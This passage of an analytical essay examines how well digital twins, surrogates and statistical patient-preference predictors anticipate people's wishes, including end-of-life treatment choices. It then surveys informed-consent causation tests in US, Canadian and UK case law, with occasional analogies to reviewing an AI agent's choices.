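*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found a similar pattern using several other language models. Overall accuracy was between 68% and 72% on the dataset behind the funhouse-mirror twins. For individual questions, most correlations across people were below 0.3, and the twins did no better than a random baseline on about half of the tasks. Correlations across one person's answers were much higher.

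The twins also made fewer of the mistakes people make. In one scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm from doing nothing than a smaller harm from acting. Among twins from five language models, between 0.2% and 9.4% refused. People may likewise mind losing something more when an agent deletes it than when it is lost through neglect, and a twin without this tendency would underestimate how much they minded the deletion. It might also undervalue a letter that someone keeps for sentimental reasons.

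The relevance of the data mattered more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma predicted answers to a personality test, using a selection of facts related to the traits worked nearly as well as using everything they had on a person, while using demographics worked less well. For a question about an old lease, a few facts about the principal's housing may therefore be more useful than hundreds of answers about her personality.

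The twins' scores were not interchangeable with people's, even when the predictions improved. The researchers tested whether each question contributed to its trait in the same way for twins and humans, and found differences in both personality tests. A person and their twin could have the same openness score for different reasons, so a twin with the correct total could still be wrong about a particular thing.

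An inbox also differs from an interview or a questionnaire because its owner wrote it for other purposes. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four older language models people's Facebook posts and asked them to answer a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and adding more did not reliably reduce the errors. The models did best for people near the middle of each trait. For people at the extremes, they often gave answers close to the average, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other.

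In all these studies, researchers could check a twin against the person's own answers. They can't do that for a patient who can no longer communicate, although some ethicists have proposed personalised predictors for that situation.

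## Predicting the treatment wishes of patients who cannot speak

A patient in a coma or with severe dementia cannot tell her doctors whether to keep her alive with a ventilator or a feeding tube. She may have left an advance directive, a document stating her wishes in case she loses the ability to decide. But most people never write one, and a directive may not cover the illness the patient develops. A surrogate, usually a close relative, then has to decide for her.

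In many countries, the surrogate's task is substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard's factual question of what the patient would have chosen in her present circumstances, had she been able to choose, from its moral claim that the right decision is the one she would have made. The main alternative is the best-interests standard, under which the surrogate chooses whatever does most for the patient's overall well-being. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, the patient's preferences matter under both standards.

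The factual question resembles the one a reviewer faces with an unlisted option, but the stakes are much higher. Stopping life support ends every option the patient has left, while continuing it may keep her alive for months when she would have refused treatment.

### How often surrogates are right

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on 16 studies of surrogates' accuracy. In each study, researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, then asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks she is unlikely to wake. Patients were asked whether they would want staff to try to revive them if their heart stopped.

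The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than those the law appointed by closeness of relationship. Several studies found that doctors did worse than either group.

Surrogates' accuracy depends heavily on the scenario. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) lists later studies and some of the earlier ones, with a median agreement of 71% between surrogates and patients. In a study of 235 pairs, surrogates were 71% accurate about severe dementia but only 36% accurate about stroke. The highest and lowest figures on the list come from a single study of 14 pairs, in which 100% of the surrogates who had watched a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted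 correctly, compared with 33% of those who had only heard a description. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that some surrogates may misjudge the illness rather than the patient.

Whether talking about treatment in advance helps is less clear. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that it does not. One study on the later list, with 300 pairs, found that surrogates predicted better when patients had discussed end-of-life care with them in detail. But two larger analyses, each with 2,750 pairs, found no reduction in errors.

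### One prediction for everyone

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a simple rule based on opinion polls could predict a patient's wishes as well as people who knew the patient. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other polls suggested that many Americans want life-saving treatment if it has at least a 1% chance of returning them to a state they find acceptable.

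From these findings, the researchers made a "population-based treatment indicator". It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. Otherwise, it predicts that she would refuse. The rule uses her prognosis but nothing about her as a person, so everyone in the same scenario gets the same prediction.

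The researchers tested the rule on scenarios from the earlier studies. They left out those that did not involve life-saving treatment or that described outcomes the polls had not covered. Many of the remaining scenarios gave no percentages, so they predicted that patients would want treatment if the wording was hopeful and refuse it if it was not.

The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are well above the surrogates' usual 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many involved the patient's current health, or familiar things such as comas and cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Even so, knowing the patient personally gave the surrogates no advantage, on average, over a rule that took no account of who the patient was.

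### The same accuracy for different patients

The two methods can be equally accurate overall but not equally good for each patient. Imagine 100 patients in a coma with almost no chance of recovery, of whom 78 would refuse life support and 22 would want it. The rule predicts refusal for all 100. Suppose surrogates are also right 78% of the time, whichever choice the patient would have made.

| Method | Right for the 78 who would refuse | Right for the 22 who would want treatment | Right in total |
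|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for everyone | 78 | 0 | 78 |
| Surrogates whose errors fall on anyone | 61 | 17 | 78 |
| Surrogates who answer with their own wishes | 61 | 5 | 66 |

The rule always predicts refusal, so patients who would refuse treatment are better off with it than with a surrogate. A patient who wants treatment is better off with her surrogate, who has a 78% chance of predicting her wish correctly.

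The consequences of the errors differ too. If doctors followed the rule, they would let 22 people who wanted treatment die. If they followed the surrogates, they would let 5 such people die and keep 17 others alive against their wishes. In this example, people should prefer the surrogates if they think an unwanted death is worse than unwanted life support, and the rule if they think the opposite. When the prognosis is good, the rule predicts that everyone wants treatment, so all its errors are unwanted treatments.

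Real surrogates may not spread their errors so evenly. The last row of the table shows what would happen if surrogates knew nothing about the patients' wishes and gave their own, which were also split 78 to 22. They would be right for 66 of the 100 patients, close to the 68% in the real studies, but for only 5 of the 22 who wanted treatment. Surrogates can therefore reach a respectable overall accuracy without any insight into the patient. Researchers could measure this insight by reporting surrogates' accuracy separately for patients who disagree with the majority.

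### Rid and Wendler's Patient Preference Predictor

Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledged that their rule misses people who would want treatment even in a coma, and proposed collecting data on who those people are. David Wendler, who helped create the rule, and Annette Rid set out a fuller version in 2014, called the Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work.

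1. A large survey asks people what treatment they would want in various hypothetical situations. It also records characteristics such as their age, gender, education and religion, along with their attitudes and relevant experiences.
2. A statistical model estimates how these characteristics relate to people's choices.
3. When a patient can no longer decide, a doctor enters her characteristics and condition, and the model estimates the probability that she would want a given treatment.

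Shalowitz and colleagues gave the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. They wrote that if 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that situation, this would be strong evidence that he would refuse them too. But a survey might include only a few such men, so the model would have to rely mostly on larger groups, such as all men over 50 or all people with degrees, which may have different preferences.

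A more detailed predictor can correct some of a single rule's errors, but it can also introduce new ones. Suppose that 10 of the 100 patients in the earlier example belong to a religious community, and that 8 of these 10 want life support, compared with only 14 of the other 90. A predictor that takes religion into account predicts treatment for the 10 and refusal for the 90, so it is right for 84 patients instead of 78. But it is now wrong for the two members of the community who would refuse, and still wrong for the 14 other patients who want treatment.

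A characteristic changes the prediction only if it moves the share of a group who want treatment across 50%. If 30% of one group and 15% of another want treatment, the prediction is refusal for both. But a doctor who sees the percentages would have more reason to look for other evidence about a patient in the 30% group.

Rid and Wendler intended the predictor mainly to support surrogates. In the example with 100 patients, surrogates would predict that the patient wants treatment for 17 of the 22 who do and 17 of the 78 who do not, so that prediction has only an even chance of being right. A surrogate's prediction of refusal has an over 90% chance of being right. Combining the predictor with the surrogate's judgment does not increase the number of correct predictions here, but it separates 66 fairly clear cases from 34 in which someone should look for more of the patient's own record.

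### Can group statistics respect a patient's autonomy?

Suppose that 90% of people like the patient would refuse a treatment, and that she would have refused it too. Some philosophers think that basing the decision on the 90% figure would still fail to respect her autonomy. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) trace this objection to John and Sharadin. The strictest form of the objection holds that a decision for a formerly autonomous person must rest only on the reasons, values and evidence that she herself used or would have used.

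The patient may have thought for years about her faith, her children and how much she could bear. None of this affects the prediction, unless it is linked to something in the survey. Another woman of the same age, education and religion would get the same 90%, even if she had thought just as hard and decided she wanted treatment. The prediction may match the patient's wish, but it would have been the same if she had wished the opposite.

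One reply is that a correct prediction is valuable even if nobody knows the reasons behind the wish. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grandfather with firm wishes about treatment if he is ever in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. His family can respect those wishes without understanding why he holds them. That is true if he has stated his wishes, but a prediction from group statistics is only a guess about what they are.

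Earp and his co-authors also point out that surrogates are often wrong, which suggests that they seldom understand the patient's reasons well either. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a daughter who relies on what her father told her has at least tried to reason from his values, even if she reaches the wrong answer.

A stronger reply is that some patients would choose to have others use statistics to decide their treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested letting people state in an advance directive whether they would prefer a surrogate or a predictor. If someone chooses the predictor, using it respects a decision she made. Following her choice would also answer another worry Earp and colleagues discuss, that patients may care how others reach a decision as well as which treatment they get.

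If a patient never said anything on the subject and has no relative who knew them well, ignoring the statistics would not bring the decision any closer to the patient's own reasons. The objection is stronger when a prediction would override a relative who has specific evidence, such as a conversation in which the patient explained what she wanted.

### What patients and surrogates want

For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people in the United States who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Twenty-one supported using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. Some thought it would give them a starting point, and one woman deciding for her husband of more than 60 years thought it might reassure surrogates that they were not alone.

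The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through clinicians at four urban hospitals. Wendler also co-wrote the study, although the interviewer had no part in developing the predictor. Participants were told to imagine that the tool was helpful, so their answers do not show how they would react to a real prediction that contradicted them.

Two of the five who did not support the idea thought surrogates should do what was medically best rather than what the patient would have chosen. Another feared that an algorithm might discriminate. Several participants, including some who supported the predictor, worried that hospitals might use it to deny patients expensive care.

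Almost everyone thought the surrogate should decide whether to use the predictor. Patients seem to disagree. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which most patients supported such tools if they improved accuracy, and cared more about predicting their wishes accurately than about sparing their families stress. A patient might therefore want doctors to consult the predictor even if her husband objected.

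The stress on families can be severe. In a study that Howard and colleagues cite, a third of people making decisions for relatives in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions did. A predictor might relieve some of this stress by making relatives feel less solely responsible, but it could also make things worse for people who feel sure of what the patient wanted. Several participants said they would not need a predictor because they already knew the patient's wishes, but even surrogates who have known a patient for decades are often wrong.

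The choice of comparison group affects fairness as well as accuracy. Howard and colleagues warn that a predictor based mainly on the views of majority groups may be inaccurate for others. They also report that even accurate data can reflect injustice, since African Americans' preference for more aggressive treatment at the end of life comes partly from a lack of trust that medical staff will do everything they can. A predictor would treat this as an ordinary preference, even though some of these patients might have chosen differently if they had trusted the staff more.

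### A predictor based on the patient's own data

In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4), a digital twin for medical decisions, to meet the objection that group statistics ignore a patient's own values. They illustrate the need for it with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no advance directive, and her husband and her parents disagree about whether she would want to continue tube feeding.

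A population-based predictor might predict that most young women with a similar background would refuse continued feeding. The P4 would instead use a general language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on text by or about S. This text could include her e-mails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. The developers could give her medical records more influence by repeating them more often during training. The P4 might then predict that S, unlike most women of her age, would want the feeding to continue.

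The proposal also allows for data from choices that patients make between hypothetical treatments while they are still well, or from questions that relatives answer about them later. The language model could be trained first on population surveys and then on the patient's own data. The P4 would estimate which treatment the patient would choose, how strongly she would feel about it, and how much she would want her family involved.

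The proposal drew fifteen responses in one journal alone, many of them critical. Several critics doubted that social media posts show what people really value, since many users present a version of themselves to others. Earp and colleagues replied in 2026 that the P4 could use other data, and that people may also feel pressure to give respectable answers when discussing future care with a doctor or relative.

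Others thought the money would be better spent encouraging people to write advance directives. Earp and his co-authors reply that decades of such efforts have had limited success. They cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes end-of-life care more likely to match patients' goals.

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox raised a more basic problem, that the P4 might default to the views most common in the language model's original training data. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical matter that depends on how developers fine-tune the model, and they want to build and test a prototype. Testing is necessary, but some evidence already supports the critics. In the funhouse-mirror studies, digital twins' answers were typically closer to the language model's usual answers than to those of the people they were meant to represent. Those twins were not fine-tuned on medical data, so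 a P4 might do better.

Earp and colleagues are too optimistic about the interview-based simulations of about 1,000 Americans. They write that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but that figure is relative to how consistently the participants repeated their own answers, so it can't be compared with the surrogates' 68%. Many of the survey questions also had more than two possible answers, and few concerned medical treatment.

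### Predicting a wish or finding evidence of it

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 can reflect a patient's values only if her data already contain evidence of what she would want. Her family could then read that evidence themselves and see whether she was joking, whom she was talking to and how long ago she said it. Fine-tuning tends to lose this context. If there is no such evidence, the P4 fills the gap with patterns from other people, as the original predictor does, but its answer may sound like the patient.

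Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's messages and other records for relevant statements, sort them into those for and against the treatment, and show them word for word with their dates and sources. The family and doctors would then decide how much weight to give each one.

Her argument is strongest when the patient left a few clear statements. If the patient once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live like her father after his stroke, her family should see the message itself. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that cites an e-mail like this as a reason for its prediction. But a language model can give a convincing reason that had little to do with its answer, so the family would still need to check the original.

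A patient's records may contain no clear evidence of her wishes but dozens of weak clues, such as how she coped with an earlier illness, which operations she refused and how she felt about depending on others. Together, these clues might settle the matter even if no single one does. A retriever would leave the family to combine them, which people are not necessarily good at. A statistical model could combine them, but only by learning from other patients how such clues relate to treatment choices.

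Developers could at least measure how much a prediction depends on the patient's own data by running the model with her data, without it and with someone else's. If the prediction stays the same each time, the family should treat it as a population estimate, even if it is written in her style.

### The Swiss prototype

Starke, Jox and their colleagues later built a predictor themselves, which they describe in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to predict whether each person would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. They used conventional machine learning rather than a fine-tuned language model.

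The researchers trained three models. One used demographic data, another used information that a hospital would probably have in its electronic records, and the third added more about the person's own preferences. To test the models, they divided the participants into five groups, trained each model on four groups and used it to predict the answers of the fifth. They repeated this until they had predicted every group's answers.

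All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners. The best model was 70.6% accurate, which is about the same as, or slightly better than, surrogates in other studies. The comparison with partners is the most direct evidence so far that models using data from other people can predict a medical preference better than the patient's partner can.

A rule that predicted "yes" for everyone would have been right about 65% of the time. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, analysed answers from the same Swiss survey, and 65.2% of the people in their sample wanted CPR. The two samples are not identical, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that all the information in the best model improved accuracy by only about five percentage points over this rule.

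The total also doesn't show how accurate the model was for the minority. Of 100 people like those in the survey, about 65 would want CPR and 35 would not. A model that is right about 71 of them could be right about all 65 who want it and only 6 of the 35 who do not, or it could be right about many more of the 35 and fewer of the 65. Those 35 have the most to gain from a good predictor, because doctors normally attempt CPR unless they have a reason not to.

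*Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a "race" toward ever more personalised predictors, driven by the belief that more detailed data will bring predictions closer to patients' true preferences. The Swiss result gives this belief only modest support. But that result covers only CPR, and more detailed data may be more useful for treatments on which people are evenly divided.

### Why nobody can check the prediction

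Every accuracy figure for surrogates and predictors measures agreement with an answer that someone gave while able to decide. Nobody can compare a prediction with what an incapacitated patient wants at the time, because she can't answer. There may also be no earlier record of her view. If doctors stop treatment and she dies, she can't later say whether they were right.

Even if she recovers, her answer does not settle the question. Earp and colleagues note that the experience may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before her illness. Patients who recover are also not a random sample, because those who died after treatment stopped are missing, much as the radio data lacked listeners' opinions of songs they never rated.

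Researchers therefore rely on hypothetical scenarios. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are likely to lose capacity soon. Researchers could record these patients' wishes shortly beforehand and compare them with predictions based only on earlier data. This would be closer to the real situation, although the patients would still be imagining a condition they had not yet experienced. If they recovered, researchers could ask them again.

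People may also misunderstand the scenario. Meier and colleagues found that only 9.3% of the people they studied in the Swiss survey correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of surviving to hospital discharge after receiving CPR outside hospital. Those who overestimated it were more likely to want CPR. A predictor trained on such answers could predict stated wishes very accurately and still recommend CPR for people who would have refused it if they had known the odds.

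It isn't clear that a predictor should aim for the choice a patient would have made. Schwan, a critic of the P4, distinguishes that choice from the one most consistent with the patient's values, and Earp and colleagues agree that the P4 should aim for the latter. They give the example of a patient whose extreme fear of needles would have made her refuse an intravenous drug, even though the treatment fitted everything else she cared about. They think doctors should not withhold the drug because of that fear once she is unconscious.

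This is reasonable, but it makes the predictor harder to test. If the patient had said in a survey that she would refuse the drug, the test would mark a predictor wrong for correctly setting aside her fear. To mark it right, someone would have to decide which of her wishes reflected her values, and might replace her judgment with their own idea of what was sensible. Courts run a similar risk when a patient sues over a danger her doctor never mentioned, because they have to decide whether to ask what she would have chosen or what a reasonable patient would have chosen.

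## Informed-consent law: the reasonable patient and the actual patient

A doctor who proposes a treatment must tell the patient about its important risks and the alternatives. If the doctor leaves something out and the treatment injures the patient, a court may have to decide whether she would have chosen differently if she had known. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work faces nearly the same question when the agent closes off an option its principal never mentioned. Unlike an incapacitated patient, a patient who sues can usually say what she would have wanted, but by then she knows how the treatment turned out and has money at stake.

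Under the Oklahoma Supreme Court's decision in *Scott v. Bradford* (1979), a patient must prove three things: that her doctor failed to inform her adequately of a material risk, meaning one likely to affect her decision; that she would have refused the treatment if she had known; and that the risk occurred and injured her. Courts disagree about whether the second requirement, called causation, concerns the actual patient or a reasonable one.

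Because of the third requirement, courts don't put a value on the lost choice itself. Richards (2011), in *Informed Choice, Not Informed Consent*, objects that the law measures a loss of autonomy by a physical injury that has no logical connection with it. A patient whose doctor withheld information from her has no claim if the operation went well. The court's answer can therefore help a reviewer judge only whether the person would have used the option, which is half the problem.

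### A patient who was unsure

The Tennessee Supreme Court's *Ashe v. Radiation Oncology Associates* (1999) concerned Patricia Ashe, a breast cancer survivor whose doctors found a tumour in her left lung in 1993. After she had surgery and chemotherapy, Dr Steven Stroup gave her 25 daily doses of radiation, which permanently injured her spinal cord and left her paraplegic. He had not warned her of this risk, which he put at less than 1% and her expert witness put at 1% to 2%.

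Ashe said at trial that she would have refused the radiation if she had known the risk, but in sworn testimony before the trial she had said she did not know what she would have done. When her lawyer asked again, she said that if Stroup had warned her she might be in a wheelchair within six months, she would have told him "I will take my chances" and refused the treatment. The trial judge struck out this testimony because it conflicted with her earlier answer, and ended the informed-consent claim without letting the jury decide it.

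The Tennessee Supreme Court agreed with a lower appeals court that the jury should have decided. It held that the issue was whether a reasonable person in Ashe's position would have consented after an adequate warning, not whether Ashe herself would have. Her testimony was only one piece of evidence. The jury could also consider her "idiosyncrasies, fears, age, medical condition, and religious beliefs".

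Under this rule, Ashe's uncertainty no longer ended her claim. "I don't know" may be the most accurate answer anyone can give about a choice they never faced, and it would be odd if only people who claimed to be certain could win.

But the judges did not explain how closely the reasonable person should resemble the patient. A reasonable person with all of Ashe's fears, beliefs and idiosyncrasies is Ashe herself, while one who shares only her age and illness is close to an average patient. Two juries could therefore apply the same rule to the same evidence but imagine quite different people.

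### Hindsight and self-interest

Tennessee was following most American courts that had considered the question. Their rule comes from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI clerk with back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, operated on his spine without mentioning a roughly 1% risk of paralysis. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. Nine years later, he still needed crutches.

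The D.C. Circuit accepted that a patient may refuse treatment for any reason that appeals to him, but it objected to relying on his testimony about what he would have decided. Once the harm has happened, even the patient can only guess, and knowing the outcome may influence his guess. A rule that depended on his testimony would expose the doctor to the patient's "hindsight and bitterness". The court therefore preferred to ask what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. It added that jurors would probably judge the patient's testimony by how reasonable it sounded anyway.

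Hindsight can mislead an honest patient about whether she would have consented if properly informed, and self-interest makes her testimony even less informative. A commentator quoted in the Hawai`i Supreme Court's *Bernard v. Char* (1995) points out that a patient who admitted she would have consented would lose her case at once. Nearly everyone who reaches trial will therefore say they would have refused.

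Duncan Fain's heart was punctured during a scan of the arteries in his lungs. He said he would have refused the scan if he had known of the danger. The trial judge told the jury that this claim was "hindsight and self-serving" and could not by itself prove that he would have refused. In *Fain v. Smith* (1985), the Alabama Supreme Court approved the instruction, although it also wanted the jury to consider a reasonable person with Fain's idiosyncrasies and religious beliefs.

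Some courts add that a claim over a patient's death from an undisclosed risk could never succeed under a rule that depends on her testimony. That is a good reason to accept other evidence of what she wanted, such as letters or friends' recollections, but it does not show that the court should stop asking what she wanted.

### The right to make an unreasonable choice

In Oklahoma, Norma Jo Scott had a hysterectomy that left her incontinent until three further operations corrected it. She said her surgeon had not told her of the risks or alternatives, and that she would have refused if he had. The Oklahoma Supreme Court held that the jury in such a case must decide whether the patient herself would have refused. Doctors have to disclose risks so that patients can make their own decisions. If the law protects only patients who would have decided as a reasonable person would, other patients lose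 that right.

In response to the worry about hindsight, the judges said that a careful doctor can avoid the problem by telling patients enough. That answer is incomplete, because doctor and patient may later disagree about what the doctor said. Five judges supported the rule, while four preferred the reasonable-person test. The rule did not help Scott, because the court upheld the jury's verdict for her surgeon and applied the new duty only to later cases.

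Margaret Arena's case in Oregon is closer to the case of an agent that closes off an option. Her surgeon described two ways of repairing a hernia by wrapping part of her stomach around her oesophagus. He used a third method instead, implanting an artificial ring he had never mentioned. The trial judge told the jury that this omission did not legally cause any injury if a prudent person would have agreed to the ring.

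The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Arena v. Gingrich* (1987) rejected that instruction for three reasons:

- A competent adult may refuse a treatment that almost anyone else would accept, so a reasonable person's choice is the wrong measure.
- Doctors must disclose whatever would matter to a reasonable patient's decision. The judges thought it circular to say that a fact matters to that decision and also that the decision would have been the same without it.
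- Causation concerns what one doctor's omission did to one patient. In no other context that the judges knew of did a jury have to decide it by imagining a different person.

Judge Deits, who dissented, had a good reply to the second argument. A patient can take a risk seriously and still accept it. If a warning lowers the share of patients who agree to an operation from 99% to 80%, it clearly matters to them, even though most still agree. She also pointed out that what the actual patient would have done is a hypothetical question too. That is true, but it is at least a question about the actual patient.

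In *Arena v. Gingrich* (1988), the Oregon Supreme Court upheld the decision and explained where it thought other courts had gone wrong. It considered their objective test a rule about proof, which judges adopted because they feared that juries would believe patients too readily. If a patient would have refused for a reason nobody could have predicted, the doctor may be excused for not mentioning the risk, but that unpredictability has no bearing on whether the omission changed her choice.

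A reviewer should likewise separate whether an agent was at fault from whether its principal lost something important. An agent that deletes a dull-looking message may have had no way of knowing that its principal treasured it, but she may still have lost something important. If the reviewer uses a reasonable person to answer both questions, the reviewer will overlook that loss.

### Mixed tests in Hawaii and Canada

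For ten years, courts in Hawaii used a compromise and asked what the actual patient would have chosen if acting "rationally and reasonably". Under this test, jurors had to set aside their own viewpoint, adopt the patient's, and then imagine him as more rational than he might have been. The Hawai`i Supreme Court abandoned the test in 1995. It had found no other jurisdiction that used the test for causation.

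The case concerned Noah Bernard, who had a decayed tooth pulled because he could not afford a root canal. The dentist also removed the next tooth and some of the bone, leaving a hole between Bernard's mouth and his sinus. Bernard never testified that he would have refused the extraction if he had known the risks. The court let his award stand because nobody could know whether he would have refused, and a jury could reach a verdict without his guess. An objective test therefore helps a reviewer, who often has no statement from the principal.

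Canada still uses a mixed test, which its Supreme Court adopted in *Reibl v. Hughes* (1980). The court asks what a reasonable person in the patient's circumstances would have done. The patient in that case had an operation to reduce his risk of a stroke, and had a stroke during or immediately after it (McGivern and Ivolgina, 2013, *Legal Liability in Informed Consent Cases*). He could no longer work, and he missed a pension he would have qualified for 18 months later. Many reasonable people might accept such an operation at once, but one who is 18 months from a pension has a good reason to wait.

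In *Arndt v. Smith* (1997), a woman caught chickenpox while pregnant, and her daughter was born with injuries as a result. She said she would have ended the pregnancy if her doctor had warned her. The majority of the Supreme Court said that the reasonable person should have the patient's "reasonable beliefs, fears, desires and expectations". She lost, and facts about her own life counted against her testimony. The trial judge had noted that she had planned the pregnancy, very much wanted the baby and distrusted mainstream medicine, and that the risk to the foetus was small.

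Three of the judges in *Arndt* preferred to ask simply what the mother would have done. *You Can't Get There from Here*, a commentary on the case, also argues for a more subjective test. The difficulty with the majority's test is that it counts only "reasonable" beliefs, so a judge must decide which of a patient's beliefs deserve to count before considering what she would have chosen.

The outcome can depend on how sympathetic the judge is. In *Husain v. Daly* (2012), a surgeon operating on a 46-year-old woman for suspected fibroids found a different condition and removed her womb, although she still hoped to have a baby. The judge found her hope reasonable even though she was statistically unlikely to have one. A judge who gave more weight to the odds might have disagreed.

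McGivern and Ivolgina report that doctors win most Canadian informed-consent cases, usually because the patient cannot prove that a reasonable person would have refused. Most patients want treatment, trust their doctors and assume that rare complications happen to other people. To win, a patient needs a "hook", something specific that sets her apart from the usual patient. The article gives no figures, but McGivern has represented patients in such cases up to the Supreme Court. If he and Ivolgina are right, the test protects some unusual patients, mainly those who can point to a specific circumstance that a judge will recognise.

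### What the doctor should have known about this patient

A doctor can't mention everything, so the law also needs a rule for which risks to disclose. The D.C. Circuit required doctors to disclose the risks that would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position, as far as the doctor knows or should know that position. It had considered requiring them to disclose whatever the particular patient would find significant, but decided that this would be unfair because a doctor could hardly know what that was.

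The UK Supreme Court went further for unusual patients in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and there was a 9% to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk, because serious harm to the baby was much less likely and the obstetrician thought most women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

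Under *Montgomery*, a risk is material if either of two things is true:

1. A reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it.
2. The doctor knows, or should reasonably know, that this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it.

Under the second part, a patient's concern counts even if no reasonable person would share it, as long as the doctor had some way of knowing about it. This gives doctors a reason to listen to their patients.

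The court also had to decide whether a warning would have changed Montgomery's choice. It found that she would probably have had a caesarean, relying partly on the obstetrician's view that most women would choose one if warned. The judges used what other women would do as evidence of what Montgomery herself would have done.

In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court considered whether doctors must mention treatments they think unsuitable. Neil McCulloch died at 39 of a heart condition. His family argued that his cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs. She had not thought them appropriate because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of an inflamed heart lining. The court held that a doctor must tell the patient about every reasonable alternative, but doctors decide which alternatives are reasonable. The cardiologist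 was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supported her judgment.

The judges gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments. If a doctor decides that four are reasonable, and a responsible body of doctors would agree, the doctor need not mention the other six. A patient who would have wanted one of those six has no claim, however strong her preference and however good her reasons. In effect, the doctor's peers decide which options she could have lost.

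Doctors must discuss reasonable alternatives even if they would not recommend them. The Oklahoma Supreme Court took this view in *Allen v. Harrison* (2016), which builds on the Scott decision. ECRI's *Informed Consent* describes the patient in that case, who had swallowed a nail. Her doctor told her to eat fibre and let it pass, and she later needed emergency surgery for a perforated bowel.

### One patient under each test

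Suppose Vera has a harmless lump removed from her neck. Her surgeon does not mention a 1% risk of permanent hoarseness. Most patients would want to know about this risk, but 95 in 100 would have the operation anyway. Vera would have refused, because she sings every evening to her late husband, who she believes can hear her. A year before the operation, she wrote to her sister that she would never let anyone operate near her voice, but she did not tell the surgeon this. The operation leaves her hoarse, and she sues.

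| Test | What the court has to decide | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, medical facts only | Would a reasonable patient with this lump have refused? | She loses |
| Objective, with her beliefs and fears (Tennessee, Alabama) | Would a reasonable person with Vera's beliefs and fears have refused? | She wins if the jury gives them enough weight |
| Mixed (Hawaii until 1995) | Would Vera have refused if she were acting rationally? | Unclear, because her refusal makes sense only if her belief does |
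| Mixed (Canada) | Would a reasonable person with Vera's reasonable beliefs have refused? | She probably loses if the judge thinks her belief unreasonable |
| Subjective (Oklahoma, Oregon) | Would Vera have refused? | She wins if the jury believes her |

If Vera sang for a living instead, she would have a good chance of winning under every test except the strictest objective one. She might care about her voice no more than she does now, but a judge would find her reason easier to accept. Whether the tests disagree depends on how ordinary her reason sounds, which is a poor measure of how much she lost.

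Suppose the operation's only risk is that Vera could lose a few of her highest notes, which hardly any patient would care about. A surgeon who has to disclose only what matters to reasonable patients would not have to mention this risk. Under *Montgomery*, he would have to mention it if Vera had told him about her singing, or if he should have realised how much it meant to her. If she had not told him and he had no other reason to know, he would not be at fault, though the loss would matter just as much to her.

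### Using other patients as evidence

The Oregon Court of Appeals held that the jury must decide what the actual patient would have done, but may consider what other patients would have done when deciding whether to believe her. In a later Oregon case, *Mandell v. Maurer*, the judges called it "irrelevant" whether a reasonable person would have acted differently. They were right that this doesn't settle what the actual patient would have done, but it would be a mistake to ignore other patients' choices as evidence.

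To see why with invented numbers, suppose an undisclosed risk injures 1,000 patients like Vera, of whom 50 would have refused the operation and 950 would have accepted it. All 50 say they would have refused, and so do 855 (90%) of the others, because of hindsight or self-interest. Of the 905 people who say this, only 50, or about 5.5%, are right. The jury could have started with an estimate of 5%, so the testimony barely changes it.

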